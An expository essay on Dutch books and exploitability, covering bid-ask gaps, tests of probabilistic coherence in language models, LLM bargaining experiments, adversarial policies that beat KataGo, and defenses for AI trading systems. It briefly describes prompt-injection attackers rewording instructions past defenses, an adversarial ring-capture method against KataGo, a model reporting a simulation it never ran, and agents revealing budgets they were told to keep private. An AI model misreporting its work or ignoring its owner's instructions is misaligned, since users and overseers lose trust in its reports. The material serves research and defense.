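An agent can protect itself by buying at a lower price than it sells. Dragonevskiy restates the statistician Peter Walley's result that such an agent avoids every Dutch book exactly when some coherent list of prices fits between its buying and selling prices. For example, an agent that buys each of the three incompatible tickets at 60p and sells each at 90p is safe, because pricing each at 66.7p is coherent. A wide gap can express ignorance, but no gap is wide enough to prevent a Dutch book if no coherent list fits.

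Such a gap may still offer little protection from a trader who can compute the answers. Suppose an agent trades tickets on one hard-to-predict bit a day, each paying £1 if the bit is 1. A hundred ordinary customers each want to buy or sell one ticket, perhaps to insure against one of the outcomes. The values they place on a ticket are spread evenly between zero and £1. An exploiter spends £1 computing each bit and then buys or sells ten tickets.

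The ordinary trades create value because these customers value a ticket above or below its average payout of 50p. The table shows the daily averages at three pairs of prices.

| Agent buys at | Agent sells at | Ordinary customers who trade | Value created by their trades | Exploiter's profit after computing | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50p | 50p | 100 | £25.00 | £4.00 | −£5.00 |
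| 45p | 55p | 90 | £24.75 | £3.50 | £0 |
| 10p | 90p | 20 | £9.00 | £0 | £7.00 |

The agent has to buy at 10p and sell at 90p to remove the exploiter's profit. These prices drive away 80 of the 100 ordinary customers and destroy almost two-thirds of the value. If computing the bit cost the exploiter nothing, only prices of zero and £1 would remove its profit, and nobody would have a reason to trade.

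If the agent instead buys at 45p and sells at 55p, it loses £4.50 to the exploiter and recovers it by making 5p from each of 90 ordinary customers. The gap between the two prices has to widen if the exploiter trades more. If the exploiter trades 60 tickets a day, the agent breaks even only by buying at 20p and selling at 80p. At 100 tickets a day, the agent loses money at any gap narrow enough for trade to continue.

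### Stake limits, refusals and proofs

Limiting stakes can be cheaper. If the agent in the example sells each customer only two tickets a day at 50p each, the exploiter wins at most £1 a day, which just covers the cost of computing the bit. Ordinary customers can all still trade. But the agent has to recognize its customers, or the exploiter can trade under five names. The limit would also cost more if ordinary customers wanted to make large trades. A daily limit does not cap the agent's total loss, so an exploiter that could compute the bits for free would make £1 a day indefinitely.

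An agent that refuses all bets is completely safe, but it gives up all the benefits of trade, and the test no longer applies to it because the test covers only agents that trade at their stated prices. It could instead refuse only those bets that turn on questions it cannot settle itself, but those are the questions on which people need insurance. It could also refuse customers who win too often. If it bans anyone who wins their first ten bets at 50p, it loses £5 to each exploiter before banning them, and it also bans about one in a thousand ordinary customers, who win all ten by chance.

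Demanding a proof works well when a short one exists. The seller of the factoring contract can reveal the factors, and the buyer can multiply them to check them and then work out a fair price. Revealing the factors removes the seller's advantage, so a dishonest seller has no reason to agree. For the hard-to-predict bits, checking a proof may take as long as computing the bit.

Computer scientists know of no simple way for an honest seller of mortgage derivatives to prove that a portfolio contains no planted trap, although a trap is easy to demonstrate once someone points to it. Arora and colleagues suggest designing derivatives whose payouts depend less on small groups of mortgages. To plant a trap, a seller would then have to concentrate so many bad mortgages that known methods could detect the pattern. Arora and colleagues have shown this only for their simplified model.

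### Treating an offer as evidence

The selling price of 55p in the example is also the right price for an agent that treats an order as evidence about the bit. At that price, 45 ordinary customers want a ticket whatever the bit is, and the exploiter buys its ten tickets only if the bit is 1. The agent therefore receives 55 orders if the bit is 1 and 45 if it is 0. If it initially thought a 1 had a probability of 50 per cent, an order for one ticket should raise this to 55 per cent. The agent can make this adjustment without computing the bit, but it needs to know roughly how much of its business comes from exploiters.

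If the agent's only customers were exploiters, any order to buy would mean that the ticket was certain to pay, and the agent should refuse to sell it for less than £1. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general result of this kind, called a no-trade theorem, in 1982. Roughly, if people start with the same beliefs and have no other reason to trade, private information cannot lead them to trade, because each side treats the other's willingness to trade as evidence. The theorem assumes that everyone draws all the right conclusions from what they know, so it does not directly cover a trader whose only private information is a finished calculation, although a cautious agent can reason in the same way.

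The buyers in Arora and colleagues' model protect themselves by assuming that every portfolio contains a trap, and honest sellers bear the cost. In one example, a seller who needs cash loses 9 per cent of the portfolio's maximum value by selling nothing. Selling derivatives to buyers with unlimited computation reduces the loss to about 2.3 per cent. If the buyers cannot check for traps, the loss is about 8.5 per cent, which is more than the loss of about 6.2 per cent from offering the mortgages without derivatives. The calculations use somewhat different assumptions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

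## Dutch books measured in language models

Researchers can test a language model for Dutch books by asking it for many probabilities, treating each answer as a price, and calculating how much profit a set of hypothetical bets at those prices would have guaranteed. The exploiters in these tests are weak: each is a small calculation or a small neural network that works on a fixed list of claims whose logical relations the researcher already knows. If a model loses to one of them, it is exploitable even though finding Dutch books is computationally hard in general.

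### Ten consistency checks

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether forecasts from eight models of that year obeyed ten rules of probability. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. Another is that the probability of "P and Q" must equal the probability of P times the probability of Q given P. A model failed a check if an exploiter could guarantee at least as much profit from its forecasts as from forecasts of 50 per cent for an event and 60 per cent for its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58 per cent of questions from prediction markets and 52 per cent of questions based on news articles.

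Models that lost less to the exploiter also tended to forecast better, but the correlation varied by rule and question set. On the market questions, the correlation between the exploiter's profit and the model's Brier score was 0.92 for the rule about "P and Q" and 0.60 for negation. On the news questions, the correlation for negation was −0.36, so the more consistent models tended to forecast slightly worse. Paleka and colleagues note that part of the overall correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

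They also tried to improve GPT-4o mini by asking it related questions and replacing its answers with the nearest consistent ones. This made the model more consistent on the rules they used for the correction, but not reliably on other rules, and it did not reliably make the forecasts more accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50 per cent passes several of the ten checks.

### Fourteen questions about tomorrow's share price

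Testing one rule at a time can miss a Dutch book that combines several rules. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) instead used a linear program to find the largest guaranteed profit from all the probabilities a model had given. The idea comes from *Revealed Rationality*, where Andrews (2026) points out that if a model passes this test, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent.

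Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading days in late 2025 and two stocks on each, for 100 stock-days. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and divided the next day's return into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a smaller rise and a larger rise. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain event. They asked about each event in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. Including the variations described below, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

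In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to the smaller fall, 0.3833 to the smaller rise and 0.8167 to "one or the other". An exploiter buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two from the model for a total of 26.1p and sells it a third of a ticket on "one or the other" for 27.2p. The payouts cancel, so the exploiter keeps 1.1p. The linear program used to find this book covers only four possible outcomes.

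The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2p per £1 ticket against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 19.9p against Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.005p of the 0.2p. For comparison, Alan loses 5p per ticket with his two claims about whales. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but their ranking by accuracy was similar to their ranking by guaranteed profit, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual share prices in training, which would affect their accuracy scores but would not justify incoherent answers.

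### Linked questions and irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions, using only GPT-OSS-120B. When they added questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, the average profit rose by 0.24p per ticket. Adding questions can never lower the largest guaranteed profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. They compared linked sets, in which the probabilities of several joint events had to add up to the probability of a single event, with sets of the same number of joint events that did not combine in this way. The profit was about 0.1p higher for the linked questions about two stocks and 0.2p higher for those about two days.

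Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a larger effect, in some cases raising the profit about tenfold. Even a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning raised it by a statistically significant amount. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a statement that the user's gut feeling put the probability at around 70 per cent. An exploiter who words the questions can therefore make the model easier to exploit without more computation.

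Giving the model a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit, but giving it a news headline about the company raised it. When asked each question five times, the model gave the same answer every time to 95 per cent of the questions. Its errors were therefore mostly consistent, and averaging the five answers made only a modest difference.

### Which models the tests cover

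The newest models in Andrews and Sarkar's test included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None did better than GPT-OSS-120B, which dates from August 2025. The Dutch book measurements described here, including this test, do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested somewhat newer models on a related rule. In one type of question, a model sees a news source's track record and its report on some claim. Suppose the model assigns a 70 per cent probability to the source being careful, and gives the claim a probability of 90 per cent if the source is careful and 40 per cent if it is careless. Its probability for the claim should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75 per cent. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer for the claim with the calculated one.

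The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent, and remained so when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency. Any gap would allow a Dutch book if the model also accepted conditional bets, which are void if the condition fails. Potash did not calculate the profit.

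### Several prices for one claim

Models are much more consistent when they can see their earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports tests of three models on 30 sets of related questions about future events. When the questions in a set were asked in separate chats, the models broke the rules of probability in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 35 per cent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88 per cent chance that it would not. An exploiter could sell it a £1 ticket on each outcome at those odds, collect £1.23 and pay out £1. When the questions were asked in a single chat, violations fell to 10 per cent of the sets for Gemini and one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B-it, a smaller open model from Google.

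Andrews and Sarkar found the same effect. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to rounding error. The model could give consistent answers, but an exploiter would have no reason to ask all its questions in one chat.

A system with several components can have the same problem even if each component is consistent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) collected prices from such systems, with a different component pricing each outcome. The prices on which party would win the 2026 election for governor of New York were 83p, 26p and 24p. Only one of the three tickets can pay out £1, so selling all three guarantees a profit of about 33p.

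Dragonevskiy tested whether a model's price depends on the format of the question, using four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The questions covered invented objects and facts such as capitals and river lengths, and were asked in Russian and English formats. The test used the probabilities the model assigned to the possible first words of its answer.

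Before the experiment, Dragonevskiy had decided to abandon the project if the median profit was below 5p per ticket for every model. This condition was met, as the highest median was 2.4p, and the medians for the two larger Qwen2.5 models were practically zero. Dragonevskiy accepted this result but reexamined the data and found larger profits from buying a claim in one format and selling it in another. These profits averaged 15p per unit staked against the smallest model and 6.4p against the 7-billion-parameter model. Dragonevskiy planned this second analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the failed test.

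Dragonevskiy also proves that standard training can produce such differences. Suppose two authors each write half the training text. The first asserts a claim and the second denies it, and the first wrote 60 per cent of the formal text and 40 per cent of the informal text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will price the claim at 60p when the question is formal and 40p when it is informal. An exploiter can then buy a ticket at 40p and sell one at 60p for a certain profit of 20p, and training the model on more data would not change this.

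Dragonevskiy accepts that a model predicting text is right to use style as evidence about the author. But someone who asks a chatbot a question chooses the style freely, and their choice is not evidence about the claim.

### Training against a bounded trader

Training can also reduce these profits. Dragonevskiy trained the smallest Qwen model on factual questions and, in some runs, added a penalty equal to the profit of a trader limited to two-ticket books. The trader could bet on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two formats. On claims the model had not seen in training, the median profit from betting on a claim and its negation was 0.3p with the penalty and 33.1p without it.

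But two of the four penalized runs collapsed. Some models gave every claim a probability near 50 per cent, and others gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Both are easy ways to avoid Dutch books, because the penalty rewards agreement between prices whether or not the prices are informative or correct.

Dragonevskiy then added a calibration term, which penalizes the squared error of the model's probabilities on claims with known answers. The table compares ten runs of this version with ten control runs trained on the facts alone.

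| | Before training | Facts alone | Facts, trader and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negation | 23.7p | 28.2p | 0.15p |
| Mean profit between formats | 9.7p | 11.6p | 4.1p |
| Correct answers on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The training also reduced profits from three-ticket books on transitivity (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C), although the trader had never used such books. Training on the facts alone had increased those profits.

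A later experiment removed the trader and kept the calibration term. The mean profit between formats was 13.7p, no better than with the facts alone, so that improvement came from the trader. For negation, calibration alone reduced the median profit from 28.2p to 11.8p, and the trader accounted for the rest of the reduction. The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from a different family. The trained Phi models lost only 0.5p with a Russian phrase for negation that was not in the training questions, compared with 12.6p for the controls.

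The trader in these runs calculated its best bet exactly from a list of valid books. In another experiment, Dragonevskiy replaced it with a small network that chose among four valid books and four decoys. The network's inputs were the prices and simple features of the wording, with no labels showing which books were valid. It learned to place about 75 per cent of its stake on the valid ones, and it trained the model about as well as the exact trader had. This is only a first step towards an exploiter that finds its own books in ordinary text, because the network chose from just eight candidates.

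Results were less stable at 7 billion parameters, where one run in four collapsed. Four further runs with adjusted settings did not collapse, but that is too few to establish that the problem is solved.

### Coherent answers that are wrong

A low score can also reflect overconfidence. Dragonevskiy checked why the 7-billion-parameter model had seemed almost perfectly coherent and found that, on every type of question, at least nine in ten of its answers were about 95 per cent or more confident in either yes or no. A model that answers yes to everything with complete certainty passes tests of paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity, and fails only on negation. The apparent gain in coherence from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters was therefore at least partly a gain in confidence. The pattern may be specific to the Qwen family, since SmolLM3, from another family, was more confident about real facts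 than about invented objects.

Removing incoherence after the fact doesn't reliably make answers more accurate. Dragonevskiy moved the untrained model's prices to the nearest coherent ones, which raised the share of correct answers on negation pairs from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent but lowered it on paraphrases from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent. This doesn't contradict Dragonevskiy's theorem about the Brier score, because the theorem uses a different measure of distance and because the Brier score can improve even when fewer answers are on the right side of 50 per cent.

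*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives an example in which a model's forecasts for two related election results are 40 and 50 per cent. The forecasts are logically inconsistent, so at least one is wrong, but logic alone can't determine which. A mechanical correction may therefore make the better forecast worse. The paper proposes comparing the evidence and reasoning behind the two forecasts.

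Inconsistency is still a useful warning of error. In every model Potash tested, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly because when two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since both routes can give the same wrong answer.

A model with a score of zero on Andrews and Sarkar's 14 events would be safe from every Dutch book on those events at the prices it gave. It could still give a different price when a question was reworded, or give a price for another event that was inconsistent with the first 14. Its probabilities could also be badly calibrated, or miss patterns that the traders in the logical induction criterion would exploit. Asking a fixed list of questions on one day also doesn't test how the model's prices will change when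 it learns something new.

### Prices that change in a foreseeable direction

Language models can update their probabilities badly even when the calculation is simple. *From Prompts to Posteriors* describes a test in which a model has to identify an invented protein from measurements, given all the relevant probabilities. After one measurement, the correct probabilities for the two remaining candidates were 97 and 3 per cent. Gemma-4-31B-it answered 64 and 36 per cent without reasoning, but gave the correct figures when allowed to reason step by step. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of a simulation it had not run, but came close to the correct answer once it could run code.

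Errors in updating can expose a model to a Dutch book even if its prices are coherent at every moment. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate how large the loss can be. Suppose an agent with £1 prices a ticket on rain at 60p. It is about to see a weather report, which it thinks is equally likely to be good or bad. It will then change its price to 30p or 70p, for an average of 50p. An exploiter can make three trades:

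1. Before the report, sell the agent 0.909 of a ticket on rain for 54.5p.
2. At the same time, pay the agent 45.5p for a contract worth 0.909 times its price after the report. This is a fair price, since the agent's average later price is 50p.
3. After the report, buy 0.909 of a ticket on rain from the agent at its new price.

The agent owes as much on the contract as it receives in the last trade, and the two rain tickets cancel, so it has lost 9.1p whatever the report said and whether or not it rains. The exploiter only needs to know that today's price differs from the average of the later prices. It doesn't need to know which way the price will move, unlike the bookie who foresaw the change in the price of a cancelled cricket match.

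In general, let D be the largest difference, across all events, between the agent's current probability and the average of its updated probabilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each update is. If the agent must always be able to cover the largest possible payment on everything it has sold, its largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of its wealth. Here D is 0.1, so the loss is 0.1/1.1, or 9.1 per cent.

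No set of bets can guarantee a loss greater than D/(1 + D). If the sure loss is L, the payoffs from bets on the event made before the update can vary by at most 1 − L, because payments must be covered. All the other bets are fair by the agent's updated probabilities and its expectations about the update, so the loss must come from those early bets. They can lose at most D times the range of their payoffs. So L ≤ D × (1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D).

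Reason and colleagues measured this kind of incoherence in statistical models and predictors for tabular data, not in language models. They simulated many updates of each model and compared the average shift in its predictions with how much the updates varied. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, was the most accurate method on seven of eight datasets. On all five classification datasets, TabPFN was at least about ten times as incoherent by this measure as a method that was usually less accurate.

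Another experiment tested how incoherence affects decisions by having eight models choose which data to collect next. Two formulas for making this choice are equivalent for a coherent model, but they disagreed on 26 to 80 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. The loss from a disagreement depended on how accurate the model was, not on how incoherent it was. For two models that were about equally incoherent, the average loss per disagreement was almost nine times as large for one as for the other.

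## AI systems dealing with more capable counterparties

The language models in these tests lost to simple calculations. Developers can look for the same mistakes and train them away, but a model that passes every test its developers can run may still lose to a counterparty that searches harder. The argument has three premises:

1. Training and competition remove the inconsistencies that somebody has found and that cost money.
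2. Everyone who has searched had limited computation, so some inconsistencies remain.
3. A counterparty with more computation can find some of these and profit from them.

If all three are true, a system can look coherent to its developers and users and still lose to a stronger system.

### What selection removes

In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an Arbital essay on AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a version of the claim about selection. His example is a money pump in which an agent pays $150 for taxi rides that end where they began. Correcting this doesn't require a theory of rationality. The agent or its programmers may notice the loss, or training may favor versions of the agent that don't take the rides.

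Other inconsistencies take too much computation to remove. Suppose an agent gives a mathematical claim A a probability of 30 per cent. It is then asked about "A and B", where B is a lemma that makes A much easier to prove. The agent now sees how a proof might go, and answers 60 per cent. An exploiter who knows which lemmas help could buy a ticket on A from the agent for 30p, sell it a ticket on "A and B" for 60p, and keep at least 30p.

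Yudkowsky claims only that humans will not be able to predict any large inconsistency in a highly optimized agent. If humans can easily work out that the agent will make a certain mistake, the agent can work it out too and avoid the loss. This reasoning doesn't cover mistakes that only a stronger system could predict.

He also lists exceptions. Training might overlook some type of mistake, or developers might make a system powerful by running fixed algorithms on more hardware while preventing it from modifying itself. He concludes that safe AI development should not depend on the system becoming coherent.

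Selection also depends on someone being able to gain by correcting the mistake. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky observes that a company's share price often jumps when the company fires a chief executive many investors had long considered a bad choice. The error lasted for years because the investors couldn't profit from correcting it. Language models still give incoherent probabilities for a handful of share-price events, perhaps because hardly anyone bets against them at those probabilities. The claim about selection is therefore too optimistic for current models, and a counterparty may not need to be especially strong to exploit them.

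### Efficiency relative to an observer

The same essay defines an agent as efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if the observer cannot systematically predict the agent's errors. A superintelligent system might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but we shouldn't expect to know in advance that its estimate is 10 per cent too high. An agent's choices are efficient if they serve its own preferences at least as well as any strategy the observer can think of. Most people should treat a modern chess program as efficient and assume that a strange move is a good one, though a grandmaster with hours to study the position might find a mistake.

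A system can therefore be efficient relative to its developers but not relative to a counterparty. The agent that priced a £1 ticket on each patient's survival at 50p is an example, since only someone who could tell which patients would survive could profit by trading with it.

A commenter on the essay doubts that efficiency matters much, because it requires the agent to be at least as good as the observer in every way, and most of the economic and safety consequences of AI arise well before that. Similarly, an exploiter only has to predict one error that the system will bet on, so it doesn't need to be better than the system in every way.

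### When a stronger model bargains with a weaker one

Critics can object that inconsistency is a minor cause of real losses. A stronger counterparty may know more, bargain better or talk an agent into concessions. The agent can also decline to trade. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes a market game against better players in which the market might well have been wrong, but any bet would have lost money on average.

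Experiments with bargaining models mostly show these ordinary disadvantages. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let versions of the company's model Claude buy and sell their belongings, with $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted, and the agents then negotiated without human approval. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5. The employees later exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

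For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. The estimated price differences could be somewhat too high, because they are based only on completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

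The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, this split is compatible with chance but also with a modest ability to tell the difference.

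In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine older models bargained over real products, including cars and houses. The baseline was deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time. When a weaker model replaced one copy, it paid 1 to 2 per cent more as the buyer or received 7 to 14 per cent less as the seller. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, although they had been instructed to keep it private unless necessary, and then paid more than the list price.

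Liang and Xu (2026) found similar differences but no simple ranking in a larger study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The seller makes goods for $30 a unit and the buyer resells them for $60, but only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 40 or 80 units. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made $931 when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which made $680 when the models swapped roles.

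When models from different companies bargained, the stronger one did not always do better. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, kept only 27 per cent of the joint gains when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. The split depended most on how much each side lost from delay, which Liang and Xu stated in the prompts. This supports the objection that bargaining position matters more than intelligence. However, a model can fail to use a strong position. In a house sale in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini kept settling at about $225,000 whichever side had the weaker position.

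*TERMS-Bench* (2026) also found evidence of persuasion. All 13 models it tested gained less when the other side's messages contained informative cues. Friendly cues led the models to concede too much.

### Why a worse bargain is not a Dutch book

If a bike's owner would have accepted $30, selling it for $38 leaves them $8 better off by their own valuation, so the sale is not a sure loss even if the bike might have sold for $65. It would be a money pump if the owner's agent sold the bike for $38, bought it back for $65 and was willing to repeat both trades. None of these studies looked for such cycles.

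In Liang and Xu's negotiation experiments, the closest thing to a Dutch book was a set of mistakes that didn't require a stronger counterparty. They told every agent to reject contracts that would lose money. When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, the weakest model from each company agreed to loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations on average, while the strongest models never did. In most of these cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from resale, which is a loss on average but not a certain one. In 29 of the 138 cases, however, the seller accepted less than the goods cost to make, a certain loss that it could have detected with one multiplication.

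Bargaining experiments show that stronger agents get better terms, but not that they do so by finding hidden inconsistencies. The models tested are also older than the strongest ones of late 2026. An agent can decline to deal with a counterparty it knows to be stronger, but this doesn't fully answer the argument, because the employees in Project Deal could not tell which of their deals a weaker agent had made.

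### Weak programs that beat a superhuman Go player

The board game Go offers direct evidence that highly capable AI systems can have hidden weaknesses. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo itself. Their best program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

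KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacking programs instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. When planning ahead, they used KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. They could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The first attacker needed only 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training computation. It tricked KataGo into ending the game too early when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This attacker still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

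These attackers are poor Go players that lose to human amateurs. KataGo would easily beat the same amateurs, so the three cannot be ranked from strongest to weakest. The attackers gained their advantage by training against one opponent that did not change. The second attacker also beat other superhuman Go programs that it had never played, and human experts learned to use its method without a computer's help.

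KataGo's developers and outside researchers then tried to fix the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new attackers against each:

- **Practice on known attacks.** KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training games. The resulting program defended well against the original attacker, but a new one won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another new attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version, at 512 positions per move, by a different trick that made KataGo give away two stones for nothing.
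- **Repeated rounds of attack and defense.** Tseng and colleagues trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, though it did worse when the defender searched further.
- **A different kind of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's. Attacks on rings of stones beat it too.

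The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that it was quick and easy to defend against any single fixed attack. However, attackers could keep training after the defense was finished.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo has the weakness because it trained only against itself, so its opponents misjudged rings of stones in the same way. This supports the claim that selection removes only the mistakes existing exploiters can find. It also shows that an exploiter can find the remaining mistakes without more computation than the agent. A trading system may be in a better position than KataGo because it can refuse a deal, while a Go player must play on. But if anyone can buy access to the system's underlying model, a counterparty can practice on that model as often as it likes before making a real offer.

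### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

Trading systems also rely on certain computations being too hard for anyone to do. They may use cryptography to keep bids secret or to confirm whom they are dealing with. A counterparty that broke the encryption could read a buyer's maximum price and charge exactly that.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always been there. They do not immediately threaten the public or affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. They now plan to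 finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The statement names no algorithms, so it doesn't show that factoring or any other particular problem has become easy. But it illustrates how a system can lose protection that depends on a hardness assumption. A system that relied on the affected cryptography did not change when the researchers made their discoveries, and its record of successful trades would not have revealed the new risk. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government what they had found, but a hostile discoverer could have kept the discovery secret and exploited it.

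Newer assumptions can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in use.

### Protections and tests

A defense against one kind of advantage may not work against another. For example, a more intelligent model may bargain better, but KataGo's strength at Go did not protect it from an opponent that had studied it. The table lists a suggested defense and test for each case.

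| Counterparty's advantage | Protection | Test before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| It finds inconsistent prices | Keep one record of all quotes and check new ones against it | Ask linked questions in separate chats and calculate the guaranteed profit |
| It has finished a longer calculation | Limit stakes, or ask for a proof that is quick to check | Give a test counterparty more computing time and measure its profit |
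| It has private information | Treat its offer as evidence, or quote a wider gap between buying and selling prices | Show a test counterparty the answers before it makes offers |
| It has practiced on a copy of the system | Limit free queries and cap total losses | Train a new attacker against a fixed copy |
| It persuades or bargains better | Set price limits that the model cannot change | Swap stronger and weaker models between roles |
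| It has broken a hardness assumption | Make the cryptography easy to replace and cap total losses | Rehearse the replacement |

The simplest protection is a check outside the model. Liang and Xu recommend that a separate program verify the profit before a weaker model accepts any contract. For a seller, the program only has to compare the payment with the cost of the goods. For a buyer, the program can also hold the budget and hide it from the model, so that the model cannot reveal it.

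Research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, also supports fixed limits. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attackers kept rewording their instructions to get past the defense in place. The two strongest defenses restricted where the inputs to an agent's actions could come from, instead of trying to recognize hostile text. A trading system could similarly take its maximum price and the payee's account only from its owner's settings.

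To test bargaining, developers can copy the design of Project Deal and have stronger and weaker models trade the same items. They should compare prices instead of relying on users' satisfaction, since users in that experiment rated good and bad deals alike. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) keeps formal offers separate from conversation, so a program can record every offer exactly. In its comparison of cheap and expensive items, weaker models did better only on the expensive ones, where a wide range of acceptable prices left more room for mistakes. TERMS-Bench includes negotiations with no acceptable deal, which test whether an agent recognizes this and walks away. To test for money pumps, developers could also offer to buy an item from the system in one chat and to sell it the same item in another.

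Testing a system only against old attacks is not enough, as KataGo's defenders found. Developers need to train new attackers against the finished system and report how much computation a successful attack took. Searches that use less computation can help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which looks for situations where a trained player can be exploited and doesn't require training an attacker.

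As Wang and colleagues point out, an attacker's success gives only a lower bound on how exploitable its opponent is. If the best attacker a developer can train makes $500 a day from a trading system, a stronger one might make $50,000. The owner should therefore cap total losses at an amount they can afford to lose, even if every test attacker has failed.
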